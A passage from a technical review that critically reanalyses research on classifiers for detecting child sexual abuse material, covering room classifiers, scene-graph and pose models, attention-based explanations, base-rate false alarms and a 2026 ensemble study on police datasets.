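The average over these six rooms was 43.4% with public references and 63.4% with police references. Part of the gain came from having fewer options, because the police images included no classrooms or dressing rooms and the network therefore chose among six room types instead of eight. The rise for studios, from 19% to 80%, is too large to be explained this way. Television studios were a poor substitute for the studios in police images, and five suitable examples largely fixed the problem.

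Recognition of bedrooms did not improve with police references. The network still recognised fewer than half of them, labelling 28% as children's rooms and 17% as living rooms. This makes it a weak basis for arguing for or against using bedrooms.

Valois and colleagues suspect that people in the pictures caused many of the errors. Few photographs in Places8 show people, but those of dressing rooms often do, and the network had apparently learned to associate children with the "child's room" class. Every image in the police sample shows people, most of them children. The self-supervised network often labelled images "dressing room", although the sample contained no dressing rooms.

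The results on the 80 ordinary photographs weakly suggest the same problem. The few-shot network usually misclassified eight of the ten photographs of children's rooms. Of the two it usually classified correctly, one shows a child and the other shows toys on the floor.

If this explanation is correct, the room classifiers also use a shortcut, inferring the room partly from the people in it. The output "child's room" would then partly reflect the presence of a child, and an investigator who combined it with the output of a child detector would be counting the same fact twice. One way to control a room classifier's input is to replace the pixels with a scene graph, a list of objects and their relations, as in *Attention over Scene Graphs* (2025).

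### The proxy-task protocol

In 2025, Coelho and colleagues turned this way of working into a general protocol. They define a proxy task as a sub-task of recognising CSAM combined with a restriction common in this work, such as having few labelled images, modest police computers or strict limits on the model's contact with the material. Their example is few-shot indoor scene classification, where the sub-task is recognising rooms and the restriction is the lack of labelled images.

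In 2014 Schulze and others found that a nudity detector based on skin regions easily confused CSAM with legal pornography. Adding sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotional tone of an image, helped separate the two.

The protocol has five steps:

1. Researchers study the data with police partners and choose a sub-task and a restriction.
2. They define the task precisely, with public datasets and rules for scoring.
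3. They test existing methods on it.
4. They design a better method, still using only legal images.
5. Police staff test the finished model on CSAM, and the results inform the next choice of task.

In the first step, the people who know the material decide which features matter. But none of the five steps involves checking which features the finished model uses, so a team could follow the protocol exactly and still end up with a room classifier that responds to the people in the images.

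Coelho and colleagues ran only their best model on police images, and only once, to spare the officers. This was reasonable, but they did not test the same network without scene training, so they can't say whether that training improved its recognition of CSAM. Their results on Places8 give some reason to doubt that it did. Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection instead of a small part of it raised the final accuracy there by 19 percentage points. Scene training then added only two or three points to the network pretrained on the full collection. Most of the network's accuracy on Places8 therefore seems to have come from training on ordinary photographs of objects.

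### False alarms on RCPD

For the test on RCPD, the network had to sort images into CSAM and everything else, rather than by room. Each of the 10,000 episodes used five reference images and 15 test images from each class, all drawn at random from RCPD. The average accuracy was 65.4%.

The network correctly labelled 91% of the CSAM images (its recall) and 41% of the others (its specificity), so it wrongly flagged 59% of the images that were not CSAM. In an average episode, it flagged about 14 of the 15 CSAM images and 9 of the 15 others. The 2024 paper reports the 91% and 41% as precision, but no classifier could have both precisions on an evenly split test. The two figures fit the reported accuracy only as recall and specificity.

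A later results table gives 65.4% accuracy, 91.0% recall and 60.6% precision for this test. That precision depends on half of the test images being CSAM. At the same rates, the network would flag 761 of the 836 CSAM images in all of RCPD and 768 of the 1,302 other images, for a precision of about 50%.

Coelho and colleagues attribute the false alarms to nudity in images that are not CSAM, and conclude that features learned from indoor scenes are relevant to recognising CSAM. RCPD's make-up allows a simpler explanation. A program that flagged every image containing a person would find all the CSAM and would not flag the 508 images without people. Its recall would be 100%, its specificity 39% and its balanced accuracy 69.5%, higher than the network's 65.4%.

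The reference images could have pushed the network towards this rule. All five CSAM references showed people, but 39% of RCPD's negatives show nobody, so about two of the five negative references in an average episode would have been pictures without people. The nearest prototype could then depend largely on whether the picture contains a person. The published result gives only totals for the two classes, so it can't confirm this. The police could check by counting how many of the false alarms contain people.

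The same network's results on a second police collection are more informative because the 4,592 images in it have six labels: CSAM, suspected CSAM, pornography, people, drawings and other. The network chose the right label 50.8% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. It correctly labelled only 24% of the ordinary pictures of people and put 60% of them under CSAM, suspected CSAM or pornography.

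Coelho and colleagues also report 53.4% balanced accuracy after merging the four labels that do not refer to CSAM. This looks like guessing, but their detailed results reproduce the figure only if CSAM and suspected CSAM remain separate classes. Guessing among three classes would give 33%. Merging those two as well gives results that are easier to interpret:

| Police label | Labelled CSAM or suspected CSAM |
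|---|---:|
| CSAM | 63% |
| Suspected CSAM | 75% |
| People | 38% |
| Pornography | 38% |
| Drawings | 8% |
| Other | 6% |

The network rarely flagged drawings or "other" images, which include documents and banknotes. It still had some ability to pick out CSAM among pictures of people, so detecting a person can't fully explain its results. But because the network received the whole photograph, this doesn't show that the room contributed.

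These figures also suggest that RCPD's false alarms may have been concentrated among images of people. Suppose the network flagged 7% of RCPD's images without people, about the rate for drawings and "other" images above. To reach 768 false alarms, it would then have had to flag 92% of the remaining negatives, all of which show people. It flagged 91% of the CSAM, so it would have had no ability to distinguish CSAM from other pictures of people. This is only a possibility because the two tests used different reference classes, but the RCPD result does not rule it out.

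Coelho and colleagues expect scene features to be useful in combination with other features, and do not propose classifying images by the room alone. Ernesto later pursued the idea of combining features with seven proxy-task models on RCPD.

### Suspects' drives and the public's photographs

Officers who have seized a drive already have grounds to examine it. A classifier only changes the order in which they see the images, and a false alarm takes up a moment of their time. They can also use the setting without treating it as a sign of abuse. Valois and colleagues cite advice from the study of NCMEC's reports to group images by surroundings and look for landmarks that could reveal where an image was made. Two pictures of the same room may help to identify a victim, even if many innocent pictures show similar rooms.

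A service that scans the public's photographs has no prior reason to suspect the person who took them. Nearly all the bedroom photographs it scans are innocent, so the same classifier produces a very different mix of correct flags and false alarms than it does in police work.

The table below applies the few-shot network's rates on RCPD to both uses. It assumes that 5% of the images on a suspect's drive and one in 100,000 public uploads are CSAM, and that the network would perform equally well in both places. These assumptions are invented for illustration.

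| | Suspect's drive | Public uploads |
|---|---:|---:|
| All images | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| CSAM images | 5,000 | 100 |
| CSAM images flagged (91%) | 4,550 | 91 |
| Other images flagged (59%) | 56,050 | about 5,900,000 |
| CSAM among flagged images | 7.5% | 1 in 65,000 |

In both columns, a flag multiplies the odds that an image is CSAM by 0.91 / 0.59, or 1.54. On the drive, this raises the share of CSAM from 5% among all images to 7.5% among the flagged ones. An officer with time to view 10,000 images would find about 500 CSAM images in random order, and about 750 by starting with the flagged ones. But an officer who never opened the unflagged images would miss 450 CSAM images, so it is safer to use the network to order the images on a drive than to filter them.

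On the public service, the network would flag 5.9 million innocent photographs to find 91 CSAM images. For half of its flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 59% to about one in 110,000. Better room recognition could not achieve this, because if 5% of the innocent uploads show a bedroom, a program that flagged every bedroom and nothing else would still raise 500,000 false alarms.

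The setting is more useful when it only adjusts a judgment based on age and sexual content. If other evidence gives an image a 50% chance of being CSAM, a flag that multiplies the odds by 1.54 raises the chance to 61%, and an officer might reasonably look at that image sooner. If other models on a public service have narrowed uploads to a group that is 1% CSAM, the same flag raises an image's chance only from 1% to 1.5%.

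Even these small gains assume that the flag adds information the other evidence doesn't. If the network partly responds to the presence of a child, and an age estimator has already found the child, the true gain is smaller. The factor of 1.54 would also change with a different set of negative images. A family's photo library consists largely of people at home, so the network might flag innocent pictures there almost as often as CSAM, and a flag would then carry almost no information.

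The weights of these networks contain nothing learned from CSAM, so police forces can share the networks with one another. Coelho and colleagues count this as an advantage. Sharing also makes it easier to reuse a network for a different purpose. A force searching seized drives can accept a high false alarm rate in return for high recall, but anyone who applied the same network to public uploads would need to measure its false alarms again on ordinary family photographs taken at home.

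## Classifying from objects, relations and poses without the image

The room classifiers received whole photographs, so their results could not separate the effect of the room from that of the people in it. A classifier that receives only a list of the objects in an image and the relations between them avoids part of this problem, because researchers can read the list and delete the people or the furniture from it. *Attention over Scene Graphs* describes such a classifier, ASGRA (Attention over Scene Graphs for Sensitive Content Analysis), and reports its results on RCPD. In 2026 Caetano and colleagues, a team that included all of ASGRA's developers, added body poses to the lists and released them as a dataset called CSA-Graphs.

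### From a photograph to a graph

A scene graph consists of triplets of subject, relation and object. For a family photograph of a boy at breakfast, it might contain these:

- (boy, on, chair)
- (boy, wearing, shirt)
- (chair, near, table)
- (cup, on, table)

ASGRA classifies the photograph in four steps:

1. Pix2Grp, a vision-language model that other researchers trained on public photographs, processes the image. It outputs triplets and a box around each object.
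2. The software turns each object into a node, which holds the object's name and the coordinates of its box. Each relation becomes an edge between two nodes.
3. A graph attention network updates every node with information from its neighbours, and then does so again.
4. A pooling step merges the nodes into a single list of numbers, from which a small network predicts the label.

The two rounds in the third step can pass information between objects that no triplet links, such as the boy and the table. In the first round, the "chair" node receives information about the boy. In the second, the "table" node receives information about the chair, which now includes some information about the boy.

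Only the first step, which produces the graph, needs the photograph. For RCPD, police staff ran Pix2Grp on their own servers and gave the researchers the graphs and labels, which the researchers used to train the rest of the classifier. The researchers left out features computed from pixels because someone might be able to reconstruct images from a model trained on them.

Pix2Grp has a fixed vocabulary of 150 kinds of object and 50 relations. It has no words for intimate body parts or for hugging, kissing or touching, but it does include "girl", "boy", "hand", "shirt" and "wearing". ASGRA's classifier can therefore use information about the people in an image, even though it doesn't receive the pixels.

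### What an attention weight is

When a node takes in information from its neighbours, the network has to decide how much to take from each. It computes a score e(i, j) for every neighbour j of the receiving node i and converts the scores into weights:

α(i, j) = exp(e(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(e(i, k))

The sum covers all of node i's neighbours, so the weights for each receiving node add up to 1. The node's new content is the weighted sum of its neighbours' contents, after some learned transformations.

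For example, the "table" node might draw on the chair, the cup and its own previous content, with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total of 11.11 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of the table's new content comes from the chair.

ASGRA uses a version of this network called GATv2. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* that the original graph attention network ranks nodes the same way for every receiving node. If it ranks the boy above the cup for the chair, it must also do so for the table. GATv2 changes the order of two operations in the score, so the ranking can depend on the receiving node.

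The weight of 0.67 is a share of the input to one node in one round, not a share of the final decision. It has no sign, so an investigator can't tell from a large weight whether the chair made the CSAM label more or less likely. ASGRA's final model for RCPD computes eight sets of weights in each of its two rounds, so any list of "most important objects" has to combine many such numbers.

### ASGRA's results on RCPD

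The team used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the graphs after training on the other four fifths. The best version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.27% and a recall of 76.55%, which together imply a specificity of 72%. The team tuned the training settings and describes no separate test set, so these figures may be slightly optimistic.

The published accuracies by category show which kinds of images the classifier gets wrong. For every category except CSAM, accuracy is the share of images it correctly left unflagged.

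| Category | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| CSAM | 77.0% |
| Not CSAM: no nudity | 84.6% |
| Not CSAM: adults | 77.3% |
| Not CSAM: children | 74.3% |
| Not CSAM: children or adolescents in underwear, in swimwear or shirtless | 72.6% |
| Not CSAM: adult pornography | 72.4% |

These categories overlap. The 76.7% overall accuracy published with them implies a specificity of about 76%, so the category results probably come from a different run than the headline figures.

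The classifier must use more than the presence of a child or missing clothing alone, and the obvious candidate is a combination of the two. In the table, it flagged 77% of the CSAM but only 26% of the other images of children. If it only detected children, however imperfectly, it would flag both at about the same rate. If it only detected missing clothing, it would flag adult pornography about as often as CSAM, but it flagged only 28% of the pornography.

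A bedroom shortcut is harder to rule out this way. It would produce many false alarms on adult pornography made in bedrooms, but RCPD has no room labels, so the police can't tell whether the 28% are mostly bedroom pictures. The 15% of false alarms on images without nudity could also be mostly pictures taken at home.

*Attention over Scene Graphs* does not state whether the test included RCPD's 508 images without people. If it did, the result is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every image that contains a person would already give 69.5%.

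The team also trained a network to recognise rooms in Places8, the public room dataset, where ASGRA reached 81.27%. It then kept that network fixed and retrained only the final classification step. Balanced accuracy on RCPD was 71.3%, compared with 72.4% for the same design trained from scratch. Features learned for recognising rooms predicted the CSAM label almost as well as features learned for predicting that label.

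The room features also describe people, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the room is sufficient. In Places8, the five objects to which ASGRA gave the most attention for "classroom" were man, boy, woman, girl and person. Valois and colleagues had suspected that their photograph-based network inferred rooms from the people in them, and the attention weights suggest that ASGRA does the same, even though it never received a photograph.

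### Scene graphs and body poses compared

CSA-Graphs covers only the RCPD images that contain people. Caetano and colleagues count 1,630 of these, of which 837 are CSAM and 793 are not. A program that flagged every image with a person would score 50% balanced accuracy on this set, so any higher score has to come from something other than detecting a person.

For each image, the dataset has a scene graph from Pix2Grp and a skeleton for each person where the software found one. A skeleton gives the positions of up to 17 body points, such as the nose, shoulders and knees, and the software's confidence in each. The team trained ASGRA's network separately on the scene graphs and on the skeletons, then trained a third model that combines the outputs and internal features of the other two. The specificities below come from the confusion matrices that Caetano and colleagues published in a supplement.

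| Input | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scene graphs | 74.5% | 72.5% | 76.6% |
| Body poses | 64.4% | 67.2% | 61.5% |
| Both | 75.3% | 75.0% | 75.7% |

The contents of a scene graph are therefore sufficient, in the sense used earlier, to predict the RCPD label to a considerable degree without any pixels. Always answering "CSAM" would be right 51% of the time, and using the scene graphs raises that to nearly 75%.

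The skeletons contain no furniture, rooms or clothes, so the pose model's 64% can't come from those features, but it may not come entirely from posture either. The positions of the body points also depend on how the photographer framed the picture and, to some extent, on the person's proportions, which change with age. The model also receives the software's confidence in each point, which averages 0.65 in the CSAM images and 0.69 in the others. Cropping, occlusion or poor image quality could lower that confidence, and the model could learn to use the difference.

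Caetano and colleagues argue that the two kinds of input complement each other, and they count the images on which the two models disagree. Readers can combine that count with the published error rates to work out how many images both models got wrong, then use the total to find how many both got right.

| | Pose model right | Pose model wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scene-graph model right | about 870 | 350 |
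| Scene-graph model wrong | 175 | about 235 |

Of the 175 images that only the pose model got right, 109 were CSAM. Of the 350 that only the scene-graph model got right, 213 were not CSAM. The team concludes that poses help to find CSAM that the objects don't reveal, while objects help to clear harmless images whose poses are ambiguous. In one example, two people are close together in poses that could mean several things, but the scene graph includes a cup, a pizza and people wearing shirts.

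That example doesn't show that the everyday objects made the difference, because the shirts alone could explain it. The disagreements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because any two imperfect classifiers disagree on many images. If these two had made their mistakes independently, both would have been wrong on about 147 images, but both were wrong on about 235. This suggests that the inputs overlap or that some images are hard whatever the input.

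The combined model corrected 143 of the scene-graph model's errors, but its overall accuracy was less than one percentage point higher, so it must have misclassified roughly 130 images that the scene-graph model got right. Its recall was 2.5 points higher and its specificity about one point lower. A police force that cares most about missed CSAM may still prefer the combined model. Lowering the scene-graph model's threshold for flagging an image would also raise recall at some cost in specificity, but the published results do not compare the two approaches.

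### How much of the graph describes people

RCPD's CSAM label depends on the presence of a child and on nudity, and the scene graphs roughly capture both. "Girl" and "boy" are among the most frequent objects. The relation "wearing" is considerably less frequent in CSAM images than in the others, and Caetano and colleagues suggest that this reflects missing clothing. A network could score well above chance by using these two cues to approximate the rule that produced the labels. The cues would not be shortcuts, because both relate to what the label means.

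The team listed the ten most frequent triplets for CSAM and for images that are not CSAM, ranked by the sum of Pix2Grp's confidence scores. Three triplets that place a person on a bed appear only in the CSAM list, and three in which a person wears a shirt appear only in the other. The numbers support the conclusion that a missing shirt is a good sign of CSAM, but not that a bed is.

The last entry in the CSAM list has a total score of 218, so any triplet missing from the list scored at most 218. "Boy, wearing, shirt" is missing, and it scored 452 in the other images, at least twice its score in CSAM. The corresponding triplets for women and girls scored at least 1.7 times as much in the other images as in CSAM.

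The last entry in the list for other images scored 305, while the bed triplets for a woman, a girl and a man scored 369, 309 and 218 in CSAM. The triplet for a girl could therefore be almost as common outside CSAM and still be missing from the list, and the one for a man could be more common there. All 896 bed detections have a confidence of exactly 1.000, while the other listed triplets average between 0.42 and 0.76. This looks more like a quirk of the software than certainty about beds, and it raised the bed triplets in the ranking. The full dataset would show how common beds are in each class.

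These totals count triplets, not images or people. The three shirt triplets occur 2,589 times in 793 images, in which the pose software found only 1,070 people. Pix2Grp evidently describes the same person several times, sometimes under different labels. It also seems unreliable about age. In the CSAM images it placed a "woman" on a bed more often than a "girl", although most of these images show only one person and all of them show a child. The graphs' information about age is thus very noisy.

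The relations add less information than their number suggests. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, explains that a few relations dominate scene graphs and that the objects strongly predict the relation between them. For example, the relation between a boy and a shirt is probably "wearing". The triplets in a CSA-Graphs graph, about 50 on average, are therefore not all independent observations.

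Some triplets are wrong. In one Places8 photograph, Pix2Grp detected a curtain that was not there, which shifted ASGRA's prediction towards "living room". Discarding low-confidence triplets did not improve accuracy, because many wrong ones have high confidence. The team also found implausible relations on RCPD and attributes them to close-ups and content that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

### Hands and heads at the top of the list

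To find out what ASGRA responds to, the team summed its attention weights over many images and ranked the objects. For CSAM, the top ten were hand, woman, head, girl, boy, unrecognised object, man, person, arm and leg. The top ten included no bed, pillow, toy or other furnishing. The most important relations included "holding" and "near".

This result counts against a simple bedroom shortcut. If ASGRA had mainly checked for a bed, "bed" would probably have ranked near the top. The method can rank furniture highly, since pillow, window, table, chair and bed were among the top objects when ASGRA recognised bedrooms in Places8. The result is also what one would expect, given the labelling rule, from a classifier that works as intended.

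Still, the list is weak evidence. Adding up weights favours objects that occur often, and one person can contribute two hands, a head and two legs to a graph that contains a single bed. The list also can't explain how ASGRA tells the two classes apart, because the list for images that are not CSAM is nearly the same. The two lists share eight of their ten objects, and the non-CSAM list has "hair" and "shirt" instead of "person" and "arm".

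The two rounds of updating also make node weights harder to interpret. After the first round, a "girl" node can contain information about a bed that it is connected to. If the network then gives that node a large weight, the reason could be the girl, the bed or the connection between them. The "unrecognised object" entry is also ambiguous, since it may stand for body parts missing from the vocabulary, blurred furniture or something else.

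### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on language models had already argued about what attention weights explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained text classifiers and compared the attention on each word with two other measures of its importance: how strongly the output reacted to a small change in the word, and how much the output changed when the word was removed. If attention showed what the classifier used, it should have agreed with both measures. For networks that read text in sequence, the average rank correlation between attention and the first measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

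Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative film review, the classifier had put most of its attention on the word "waste". They moved the attention to other words, notably "was", and the prediction stayed the same. A reader who saw only the second set of weights would have got an absurd explanation of the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the second argument. A classifier learns how to compute its attention weights while it learns everything else, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, one text at a time, which does not show that training would ever produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention can offer an explanation without being the only possible one.

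They proposed tests for deciding when attention is informative. One is to make all the attention weights equal and retrain the classifier. On a task of recognising diabetes from hospital records, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights mattered there. On news articles the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the classifier hardly needed the learned weights and they can't explain much about its decisions. Another test is to train the same network several times from different random starting points and see whether the weights stay similar.

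A third test used the learned weights in a simpler network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights and 0.404 with equal ones. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, even outside the network that had produced them.

Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much better with the first importance measure when a network processed each word separately and then averaged, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.84, than when it processed the words in sequence. A likely reason is that a sequential network mixes each word with its neighbours before it applies attention, so the weight on a word partly belongs to the words around it. ASGRA's network mixes nodes in the same way, so it is closer to the networks in which attention agreed poorly with that measure.

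Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) tested attention as an explanation for graph networks' outputs in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*. They used an artificial task called Infection, in which the correct explanation is known to be the path from an infected node to the node in question. They ranked edges by their average attention and measured how well the ranking identified the path, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranking scored 0.47 for GATv2, the network that ASGRA uses.

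They argue that the problem was the averaging, not the attention. If an edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first round, but its information then passes through an edge with a weight of 0.25, only 0.225 of it arrives. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results raised the score to 0.86. The ASGRA team describes accumulating weights over images but doesn't describe a correction like this, which might change its ranking.

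Shin and colleagues tested the corrected weights on seven real datasets by suppressing one edge at a time and measuring how much the network's confidence fell. The weights' correlation with that fall was 0.69 to 0.88 for the original graph attention network with two rounds, but only 0.05 to 0.27 for GATv2. The weights were better at predicting whether GATv2's answer would change. These tasks concerned single nodes in citation and web networks, so the figures may not carry over to whole scene graphs.

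Researchers have not fully settled whether attention weights can serve as explanations. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) describes this use as contested, while *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) reports a consensus that the weights are unreliable as faithful attributions. *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation* (2025) cites a practical rule that researchers should check that changes in attention go along with changes in performance before treating attention as an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to know which inputs mattered should instead use existing methods designed to measure that.

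ASGRA's attention lists seem a reasonable source of hypotheses about what the classifier uses, and the absence of furniture from them is mildly reassuring. But the team has not published a test with equal attention weights, a comparison across random starting points or a check against another importance measure.

### The missing test: the same model without people

Removing the people from the graphs and retraining the same model would show more directly how much the setting contributes. Neither paper reports this ablation, a test that removes part of a system's input to see how much performance depends on it. Researchers no longer need a police officer to run it for them, because the test needs only the graphs, and CSA-Graphs is open to academics who explain their purpose and accept a use policy.

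The labels "man", "woman", "boy", "girl" and "person" should be deleted, along with hands, heads and hair, which also reveal people, and shirts, which usually imply a wearer. The unrecognised objects should go too, since some may be body parts. That would leave furniture, toys, windows, food and similar objects, with the relations among them. The model should then be trained and scored on the same five folds as before.

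If balanced accuracy were near 50%, the setting, as far as Pix2Grp can describe it, would not predict the label in RCPD, and the 74% would come from the people or from their connections with the objects. If it were near 70%, the furniture alone would predict the label almost as well as the full model does, and a bedroom shortcut would become a serious possibility. A second model that receives only the people, body parts and clothes would show how much the furniture adds.

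Three precautions would make the result easier to interpret:

- Deleting people leaves a trace. A close-up may have no objects left, and an empty graph could itself predict the label. A model that receives only the number of remaining objects would reveal how much this contributes.
- Boxes around furniture also show how a picture is framed, so the test should run once with the box coordinates and once without.
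- The researchers should also score the model only on images that show a child. Otherwise a toy could help merely by indicating that a child is present. The public graphs have no verified ages, so the police might have to supply that grouping.

These precautions may not remove all information about people, because Pix2Grp uses the whole photograph. It may be more likely to report a bed when someone is lying down, so the "bed" node could still contain some information about the person after the person's node is removed. A good score without people would therefore be an upper estimate of what the setting predicts.

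The test should also include a much simpler model that receives only a count of each object. For the related task of predicting whether people would consider a photograph private, *Content-based Graph Privacy Advisor* (Stoidis and Cavallaro, 2022) presented a graph-based classifier that used the type of scene and the number of objects of each kind. *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities* (Xompero and Cavallaro, 2025) later found that the graph component in such systems had a negligible effect, and that a model relating privacy to scene types, with only 732 trainable parameters, did about as well. If object counts alone reached 74% on CSA-Graphs, ASGRA's relations and attention weights would explain very little.

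The ablation would measure sufficiency, not reliance, because the original ASGRA may ignore the furniture. To test the original, researchers could keep its weights fixed, leave the people in each graph unchanged and swap the furniture for that of another image. If the predicted label often changed, ASGRA would be relying on the setting. Swapping is better than deleting because, as Shin and colleagues point out for edges, deletion can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may then change because the graph is unusual, not because the furniture is missing.

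## How much each single cue predicts in the 2026 ensemble study

Scene graphs put people and furniture into the same input, so ASGRA's score on RCPD could not show how much each contributed. In *Classifying by Proxy*, Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues (2026) separated the input by task, running seven ready-made models on RCPD that were built for tasks such as detecting nudity, estimating age and recognising scenes. They measured how well each model's output predicted the CSAM label, alone and combined with the others. Nudity features predicted it best, and scene features did far better than age features. The study does not show that the setting matters more than the child's age.

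### Seven models and a set of decision trees

The system classifies an image in four steps:

1. Each model processes the image and produces features, a list of numbers that describes it. For the six neural networks, the team took this list from inside the network instead of using its final answer. The seventh model is a formula for skin tone and gives a single number.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens each list. It replaces the numbers with a smaller set of combinations that keeps at least 80% of the variation between images. The team ran every experiment with and without this step.
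3. The software joins the lists. The result has 7,041 numbers per image without PCA and 753 with it.
4. XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, classifies the image from the joined list. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the numbers, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left.

The tasks largely follow the signals Laranjeira and colleagues measured in 2022, with body pose added. The age model is the face-based one from the 2018 detector. If an image shows several faces, the system uses the face with the lowest estimated age. If the face detector finds no face, the system enters zeros for age and skin tone.

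Only the decision trees learn from RCPD. Other police forces can therefore use the seven models without receiving anything derived from CSAM, but they would have to train the trees themselves. Because the trees learn from RCPD, they can also pick up any regularity in it that the features express.

### Why the study has three different scores

The team set aside 20% of RCPD as a fixed test set and divided the rest into training and validation images. It also ran a five-fold cross-validation.

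| Evaluation | Models used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Cross-validation, average of five folds | All seven | 89.9% without PCA, 90.0% with PCA |
| Validation set | Best combination, with PCA | 91.9% |
| Test set | The same combination | 87.0% |

The validation score is the highest because the team used the validation set to choose the combination. They tried all 127 combinations of the seven models, each with and without PCA, and the best of 254 scores on one small set of images is partly luck. The team had also tuned the trees on these images. Ernesto, Avila and colleagues had warned in *Proxy Tasks Ensemble for Explainable Inference in Sensitive Data* (2025) that a combination chosen this way may not work as well on other images.

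The test images played no part in that choice, so 87.0% is a fairer estimate, but it is imprecise. The published recalls and precisions are consistent with a test set of 428 images, 156 of them CSAM. The best combination correctly flagged 131 of the 156 and wrongly flagged 27 of the other 272. With so few images, chance could move the balanced accuracy by about three points in either direction.

The cross-validation average is steadier than a single result because it covers five test sets. Without PCA, the five folds ranged from 86.4% to 92.8%, so a single result of 87.0% is not unusual. The average may be slightly too high because the team tuned the trees to maximise it, though it tried only five settings. It is therefore reasonable to expect between 87% and 90% on new images with RCPD's mix. The abstract of *Classifying by Proxy* gives only the 91.9%.

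### What each model's features predict alone

The team also trained the trees on one model's features at a time and scored them on the validation set.

| Features | Numbers per image, without / with PCA | Balanced accuracy without PCA | With PCA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nudity | 768 / 256 | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| Scene, few-shot network | 384 / 128 | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| Objects | 768 / 32 | 83.6% | 82.9% |
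| Pose | 768 / 16 | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| Scene, general network | 256 / 64 | 77.8% | 75.3% |
| Age and gender | 4,096 / 256 | 59.4% | 52.1% |
| Skin tone | 1 / 1 | 52.2% | 50.2% |

The general scene network learned from Places365. The few-shot scene network is the one that Coelho and colleagues built for police work.

Small differences in this table mean little. The published rates are consistent with a validation set of 342 images, 136 of them CSAM, so each of the higher scores is uncertain by three or four points. The skin-tone score changed by two points between the columns, although skin tone is a single number that PCA can't reduce. The trees' settings probably caused that change. Chance can't explain the large gaps, such as the one between scene and age.

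The first column names the task each model was trained to do, but the model's features can contain other information. A network that learns to detect nudity has to represent bodies, clothes and skin, and probably much of the background too, and the trees can use any of this. A high score therefore shows that something in the features is enough to predict the label, but not that the named cue is enough.

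The pose features scored 82%. When Caetano and colleagues gave a classifier only the positions of body points, it reached 64% on RCPD's images of people. It would score about 72% on the whole collection if it also correctly cleared every image without people. Some of the difference between 72% and 82% may come from the classifiers, but the pose network computes its features from the pixels, so they can also describe skin, clothing and surroundings. After PCA, 16 numbers were enough to reach 82%, which suggests that the trees needed only a coarse description of the image.

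### A perfect nudity detector that ignores age

Nudity features alone did almost as well as the best combination. Adding other models' features raised the validation score from 90.5% to 91.9%, equivalent to correctly classifying about four more CSAM images or six more other images. Ernesto and colleagues warn that RCPD's composition may favour nudity detection. The calculation of this effect below uses the collection's published counts and is not part of the study's results.

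A detector that recognised nudity and sexual activity without error but had no information about age would flag all 836 CSAM images in RCPD and all 286 images of adult pornography, but none of the other 1,016 images.

- Recall is 836 / 836, or 100%.
- Specificity is 1,016 / 1,302, or 78.0%.
- Balanced accuracy is therefore 89.0%.

This hypothetical detector can't distinguish a child from an adult, yet it would score within the range expected of the full system. Its score depends almost entirely on which images are in the test. The table repeats the calculation for smaller groups of images, and for a second hypothetical detector that recognises children aged 13 or younger without error but has no information about nudity.

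| Test images | CSAM | Others | Nudity detector | Child detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All of RCPD | 836 | 1,302 | 89.0% | 84.6% |
| Images with people | 836 | 794 | 82.0% | 74.7% |
| Images with nudity or sexual activity | 836 | 286 | 50.0% | 100% |
| Images showing a child | 836 | 402 | 100% | 50.0% |

The first two rows show the effect of easy negatives, images that a classifier can easily dismiss. Including RCPD's 508 images without people raises the nudity detector's score by seven points and the child detector's by ten, but neither gets better at separating CSAM from other pictures of people.

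The third row matters most for telling CSAM from adult pornography. The nudity detector flags every image in that comparison, so it does no better than guessing. If an officer used it on a drive of legal pornography, every picture would be a false alarm.

The same easy negatives probably raise the real system's score. A police officer who examined plots of the combined features found a separate cluster containing only images without people. A proportional share of these in the test set would be about 102 images. If the best combination flagged none of them, all 27 of its false alarms would be among the other 170 negatives, and its balanced accuracy on images with people would be about 84% instead of 87%.

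However, the best combination seems to use more than nudity. If the test set contained a proportional share of the adult pornography, it had about 57 such images. The combination flagged 84% of the CSAM, so if it responded only to nudity, it should have flagged roughly the same share of the adult pornography, or about 48 images. It raised only 27 false alarms in total, so even if all of them were adult pornography, it correctly cleared about 30 of the 57.

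Some of the additional information may be in the nudity features. With PCA they scored 90.5%, slightly more than the 89.0% that a perfect nudity detector that ignored age would score, and no real detector is perfect. The margin is only a few images, so this is weak evidence. If the margin is real, the features could reflect apparent age or some other difference between the two kinds of image, such as how adult pornography is lit and staged. The overall scores can't separate these possibilities. The police could learn more by scoring the system only on the 1,122 images with nudity or sexual activity, which are already labelled.

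### Girls in swimwear

The team used t-SNE to see how the features arranged the images. This method places images on a flat plot so that those with similar features tend to be close together. The researchers saw the images as coloured dots, while the officer responsible for RCPD saw a version of the plot with the images themselves and described the groups to them.

In the plot of the nudity features, the officer found clusters that differed by gender, level of nudity and whether the content was pornographic. Cartoons and advertisements formed their own dense cluster. Images of girls in swimwear were near adult pornography, while those of boys were further away.

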